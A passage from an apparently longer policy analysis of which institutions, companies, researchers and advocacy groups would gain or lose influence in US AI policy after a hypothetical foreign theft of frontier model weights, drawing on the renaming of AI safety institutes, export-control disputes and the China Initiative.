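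State legislatures would be in a weaker position because their members generally can't see classified evidence and states don't control exports. Opponents of state AI laws could argue that protecting models from foreign spies is a federal job and that one national law should replace the states' rules.

The alarm over Mythos did not lead to that result, however. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine noted that the June order did not address overriding state AI laws, which had been a White House priority six months earlier. States could also act on a theft themselves. California, for example, could require developers to report stolen weights even if no one had yet been hurt.

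### How two safety institutes lost the word "safety"

Government bodies that test AI models have already changed their names without a theft. On February 14, 2025, Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* announced a new team on criminal misuse and a partnership with the Defence Ministry's science laboratory. The institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech, but Technology Secretary Peter Kyle said that the institute's work "won't change."

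The U.S. AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), Lutnick presented the new name as a retreat from security-based regulation, complaining that officials had used "censorship and regulations" under the guise of national security. But he also told CAISI to test models for risks such as cyberattacks and chemical weapons, look for hidden backdoors in foreign systems, and oppose "burdensome" foreign regulation of American technology.

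In *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, Chris MacKenzie of the advocacy group ARI welcomed the change at the time as a continuation of the institute's core mission. In May 2026 NIST, CAISI's parent agency, also dropped "safety" from the name of its AI Safety Consortium, citing new goals that included innovation and adoption (The National, 2026). By late October CAISI had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI, FedScoop reported in *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). The latest name matches Trump's campaign to call AI "super intelligence," which Hendrix (2026) described in *Does the Trump Administration’s Campaign to Rebrand AI as ‘Super Intelligence’ Matter?*

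An institute's name is a poor guide to its influence. The British institute took a security name but kept its standing as an expert body. According to Transformer, it has almost six times CAISI's funding and more than three times its staff. OpenAI's and Anthropic's published documents on their mid-2026 models credit the British institute with finding several vulnerabilities and CAISI with none. In Britain, the clearest losers were people who worked on bias and free speech, because the institute dropped those subjects. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, saw the defense partnership as a turn toward military and national security uses of AI.

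CAISI lost influence in 2026. In April the White House removed its new director, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, after four days. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, summarizing a *Wall Street Journal* story, reported that in June officials told CAISI to pause its public reports on AI models while the government put Trump's order into effect. The Next Web's *The White House is at war with itself* described a struggle over model testing among the Commerce Department, national security officials and pro-industry aides.

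CAISI still has a role. Its task force on national security testing had grown to more than ten agencies by May, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*. In late 2026 the renamed center was seeking public comment on draft guidance for measuring how much AI helps people carry out harmful tasks. The Business Software Alliance, an industry group, called CAISI the "right institutional home" for evaluating AI, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* (2026).

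A theft could bring CAISI more work, because officials would need to know what the stolen model could do, but funding is a more immediate limit. The center has about $15 million this year, according to Transformer. A House bill would raise that to $20 million and write CAISI's role into law, while the draft Great American AI Act would authorize $100 million. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI, who did not limit his point to accidents, thought a frightening event could suddenly create interest in "beefing up CAISI."

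### Large companies and the incumbency argument

The biggest AI companies could gain contracts and political access after a theft. Officials who wanted only well-protected suppliers would probably turn to companies that could afford guarded buildings, isolated networks and staff vetting. The biggest companies also already work with the armed forces. In May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements to use eight AI companies' products on its classified networks, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026).

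In *The LLM Mirage*, Gupta and Reddie (2026) offered a broader reason security policy may favor large companies. They argued that officials measure AI risk by computing power because it is easy to count. President Biden's 2023 order, for example, set a threshold of 10²⁶ training operations. Once rules depend on computing power, the companies that own most of it can influence what evidence regulators see and which risks they consider important. Large companies can also afford reports, secure facilities and outside evaluators, while small laboratories and public-interest researchers often cannot.

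A high threshold weakens this argument because it exempts most small developers, so the direct costs fall mainly on the companies that Gupta and Reddie expect to benefit. They also gave no figures for compliance costs. Their own proposal could be harder on small companies, since anyone who wanted to deploy or export advanced capabilities would have to show that those capabilities did not materially increase risk. Gupta and Reddie acknowledged that central testing could become a bottleneck that helps companies with privileged access.

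The argument that regulation favors incumbents is more convincing for rules on protecting weights, because many security costs are no lower for smaller companies. Suppose a secure facility costs $100 million a year. That would be 0.5% of revenue for a company that takes in $20 billion a year, and 20% for one that takes in $500 million. A start-up whose model became valuable enough to steal would face this cost just as it began to compete with the leaders.

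Government policy could offset some of this advantage. A June directive told national security agencies to buy AI from diverse suppliers so they would not depend on one company. Security subsidies could also help smaller developers. Political access does not guarantee protection either, as Anthropic learned when BIS restricted its models.

### Victim or negligent company?

The company that lost its weights would want people to see it as the victim of a foreign intelligence service that no business could have stopped. The opinion piece in The Cipher Brief makes a serious case for that position, arguing that private companies lack the government's tools for dealing with state hackers. It proposes classified warnings, voluntary security guidelines and a federal agency responsible for helping AI developers. On this view, a theft would be a reason to support the company.

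Critics of the company whose weights were stolen would point to earlier warnings. OpenAI or Anthropic would find it hard to claim surprise, given the reported assessments that neither could keep out state hackers. Congress could demand the company's security records, and customers or shareholders could sue. The company might then lose its standing as an expert on AI safety, even if its safety research had been sound.

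An AI company that agencies depend on could survive a harsh official report on a theft, as Microsoft did, while a smaller one might lose its contracts. In 2023 Chinese hackers used a stolen Microsoft key to read American officials' email, including the commerce secretary's. The Cyber Safety Review Board, a federal panel with members from government and industry, concluded in 2024 that the intrusion was preventable and that Microsoft's security culture was inadequate. The company's president had to answer questions in Congress, but Microsoft remained one of the government's main software suppliers.

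Other AI companies would have mixed interests. They could argue against new rules for everyone by calling the robbed company unusually careless. Or they could say that no company could have stopped such an attacker, which would strengthen their case for government help but also make their own models look vulnerable to theft.

### Chip makers and open models

Chip makers would mainly risk losing access to the Chinese market. A thief needs advanced chips to run a stolen model at scale, so a theft would strengthen the case for limiting chip sales. Nvidia has called such controls "misguided," according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, while Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called for tighter ones. Nvidia would therefore probably lose this argument, and Anthropic would probably gain from it unless the stolen model was its own.

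Nvidia could still argue that export controls would achieve less if Chinese developers used a stolen model to train smaller ones, as The Cipher Brief warned, because they would then need fewer advanced chips. Sales to new secure data centers in the United States could also make up for some of Nvidia's lost sales in China, particularly since Beijing has discouraged Chinese companies from buying American chips.

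Open-weight developers publish their weights, so no one needs to steal them. Their main risk is that officials would start treating weights in general as dangerous exports. A hastily written rule might require a license to send any powerful model abroad, which would make open publication nearly impossible.

In August the Trump administration's national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, said he wanted American open-source AI to become the preferred choice of "planet Earth," according to Nextgov/FCW's *Top cyber official wants US open-source AI adopted worldwide* (2026). On the same day the White House told developers that its voluntary testing program would not cover open-weight models. Start-ups that release such models therefore avoid a review, but they also have no government test results to show cautious customers. If China used stolen weights to offer a cheap AI service, Cairncross could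 argue that the United States needed a free alternative even more.

### Who profits from the race with China?

Transformer argued that technology companies have promoted the idea of an AI race with China because it helps them win contracts and avoid regulation. It gave the example of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, who told American intelligence officials in 2017 that China had started an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions in government money to keep up. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can match people across most kinds of work. An official who looked into the claim concluded it was a sales pitch.

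Other companies used the argument against regulation. In 2024 a website funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz warned that SB 1047, a California bill on testing powerful models, would "let China take the lead on AI." A group funded by Meta made similar claims in advertisements against state AI laws. Scale AI, which sells data and testing services, bought a full-page newspaper advertisement in January 2025 telling Trump that America had to win the "AI war." Its chief executive had earlier asked Congress to adopt military AI faster. Scale won a $249 million Pentagon deal in 2022.

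It is unclear how much these appeals changed policy, and the same is true of the companies' letters to the White House. California's governor vetoed SB 1047, but many people opposed the bill for reasons unrelated to China, and the state passed SB 53 a year later. Companies also cite competition with China to argue for opposite policies, as in the dispute over chip exports, so fear of China does not by itself determine which company wins.

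Not everyone who warns about China sells AI. Transformer acknowledged that some advocates are sincere, and reported that Open Philanthropy, a foundation concerned with global catastrophes, had funded research groups that influenced Biden's chip controls. The article disclosed that the foundation, now called Coefficient Giving, is also Transformer's main funder. Leopold Aschenbrenner's motives are harder to judge. He warned of a race with China in *Situational Awareness* and then started a hedge fund that invests in chips, energy and data centers, but he may believe what he wrote.

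The sincere case for protecting AI technology from theft does not depend on a race to AGI. David Shedd, a former acting head of the Defense Intelligence Agency, told a House committee in June that China combines hacking, human spies, academic work and investment to acquire American technology (Magnier, 2026, *US hearing warns Chinese economic espionage now targets AI*). Someone could accept that account and still reject the claim that safety rules would hand China victory. In a letter to the White House that month, Republican Senator Ted Budd wrote that the country could not ignore the risk of adversaries taking its technology (Senator Budd's office, 2026). He also asked officials to let CAISI keep publishing.

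A confirmed theft would make people like Shedd more credible, and companies could use some of that credibility to argue for measures they want. One way to tell whether a measure serves security is to ask whether it would help catch or stop a thief. Better protection for weights would, but freedom from rules on bias or consumer protection would not.

### Safety researchers, civil-liberties groups and evaluators

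Policymakers could become more willing to listen to safety researchers, some of whom have requested stronger laboratory security for years. Several already work close to government, including Paul Christiano, CAISI's head of AI safety, who once led OpenAI's research on making models follow human intentions. A theft would give them a chance to argue that weak security at a company with a dangerous model is a safety problem as well as a business problem.

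Researchers who favor cooperation with China would lose influence. In 2026, when Senator Bernie Sanders appeared with two Chinese scientists and called for international cooperation on AI, conservatives accused him of "schmoozing" with Chinese officials. The head of the Meta-funded group said that lawmakers asking for more regulation were walking into a Chinese propaganda campaign. After a theft, safety researchers might have to choose between joining the security effort and defending a less popular position. Those who joined would gain access to officials but might have to stop publishing some of their findings.

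Civil-liberties groups would face more secrecy and more surveillance of laboratory staff. Britain's decision to drop bias and free speech from its AI institute's work suggests how easily officials can set these groups' concerns aside when they focus on security. But the groups could turn to the courts instead of expert committees. TikTok and its users persuaded judges to block Trump's first orders against the app, and groups that could show harm from a rule on AI staff might also win.

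Civil-liberties advocates might find allies among opponents of regulation. Christopher Koopman, head of the Abundance Institute, a think tank that promotes new technology, complained that companies cannot see or contest the NSA's secret benchmark, according to Breaking Defense. A civil-liberties lawyer could make nearly the same complaint about a secret list of employees.

After a theft, outside evaluators would risk losing the access to models and the permission to publish that they need, because every outsider with access would look like a possible source of a leak. A company could also use security as an excuse to keep away evaluators who had embarrassed it. Gupta and Reddie pointed out that evaluators who depend on a company's own interface can test only what the company lets them reach.

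Some testing can still become public even when security agencies are interested in it. In October Scale AI published DualChem, a benchmark of 600 chemistry questions developed with CAISSI. Scale tested about 30 leading models and found that the best answered roughly 67% correctly. The models often answered even when they recognized that a question could have harmful uses. Scale kept the questions private so that developers could not train models to pass.

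The arrangement is only a partial model for independent testing, because the government chose the subject. Scale also sells services to the government and has used warnings about China in its lobbying. Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology adviser, is a former Scale managing director. A nonprofit evaluator without such ties might find it harder to get access, though the White House's December 31 deadline for hiring safety auditors should increase demand for outside testing.

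### Foreign-born researchers and the China Initiative

Foreign-born researchers have the most at stake personally, since they could lose their jobs after a theft. The deemed-export rule generally does not apply to permanent residents, so a Chinese engineer with a green card could keep working even if a license requirement excluded a colleague on a temporary visa. The case of Wen Ho Lee, an American citizen, showed that neither a green card nor citizenship would protect an engineer from suspicion.

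The most relevant recent precedent is the China Initiative, which the Justice Department started in November 2018 to prosecute economic espionage and trade-secret theft that benefited China, and ended in February 2022. Eileen Guo, Jess Aloe and Karen Hao (2021), in *The US crackdown on Chinese economic espionage is a mess*, examined 77 of its cases for MIT Technology Review. Only 19 included a charge under the Economic Espionage Act, and almost 90% of the defendants were of Chinese heritage. In many of the other cases, prosecutors accused academics of failing to disclose Chinese jobs or funding.

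Several of those cases failed. A judge acquitted Anming Hu, an engineer at the University of Tennessee, in September 2021. Four months later, prosecutors dropped their case against Gang Chen, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. When the department ended the program, Assistant Attorney General Matthew Olsen said he had found no evidence of bias in the department's decisions but that the program had created a harmful perception of bias.

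The threat was real in some cases. In November 2021 a jury convicted Xu Yanjun, a Chinese intelligence officer, of trying to steal aircraft engine technology. But the Justice Department could bring such charges without a program named after one country. After the China Initiative ended, it charged Linwei Ding, the former Google engineer, and won a conviction.

*Caught in the Crossfire* (Xie et al., 2023) reported a survey of 1,304 university scientists of Chinese origin, conducted between December 2021 and March 2022. About 72% did not feel safe as academic researchers, and 61% had thought about leaving the United States. Of those who had received federal grants, 45% said they now avoided applying for them. An advocacy group that had opposed the China Initiative ran the survey, and people who felt threatened may have been more likely to respond. Many of those who had thought about leaving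 may also never do so.

Xie and colleagues also used the addresses on scientific papers to track where researchers worked and found that more scientists of Chinese origin were leaving American institutions for China. That trend began before 2018, and China was spending heavily to attract scientists, so the initiative can explain only part of it.

*The Impact of US–China Tensions on US Science* (Jia et al., 2024) gives better evidence of an effect. It compares groups of American life scientists during a related series of investigations by the National Institutes of Health. After 2018, scientists who had collaborated with researchers in China became less productive, especially as measured by citations, than those who had collaborated with researchers in other countries. The pandemic may account for some of the difference because China kept its borders closed for so long.

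AI researchers have more bargaining power than most university scientists because companies compete for them, and those companies would have a strong reason to defend them in Washington. Researchers on temporary visas benefit less from this competition, since they need an employer to sponsor them. At the June hearing where Shedd testified, John Yang of the civil rights group Asian Americans Advancing Justice called for "a scalpel, not a sledgehammer," as Toner had.

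### Choices in the first weeks

The Fable dispute gives some idea of who would be involved in the government's response to a theft. According to a Politico account that Transformer summarized, the first White House discussions included Cairncross, Bessent, Lutnick and Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS. CAISI's director, Chris Fall, held technical meetings with Anthropic and officials the following Monday. CAISI had reportedly tested the model days before the shutdown, but its results seem to have had little influence on the decision.

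| Early choice | What would strengthen security agencies | What would give other groups more influence |
|---|---|---|
| Who briefs Congress | Only the FBI and NSA, in closed sessions | CAISI also explains in public what the stolen model can do |
| Who investigates the company | The FBI, as part of a secret criminal case | An independent panel also publishes a report on the company's security |
| Who may handle weights | The government excludes people by nationality | The company limits and monitors access by job |
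| What happens to safety tests | The government classifies the results | Evaluators publish them without the most dangerous details |
| How long emergency rules last | They have no end date | They expire unless Congress renews them |

Who briefs Congress matters because members often start drafting bills before they have much independent information. If they heard only from the FBI and NSA, they would learn mostly about the thief. In a public briefing, CAISI could tell them how dangerous the model was and whether the company had tested it properly. The company would also send lobbyists, who would have much more reason to talk about China than about the company's own security.

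Independent experts' influence would also depend partly on how quickly they reported. In 1999 Rudman's panel reported in time to influence Congress, but the Stanford critics of the Cox report did not. Evaluators who had access to the model and permission to publish before the theft could report within weeks. Those who had to negotiate access afterward would probably be too late.
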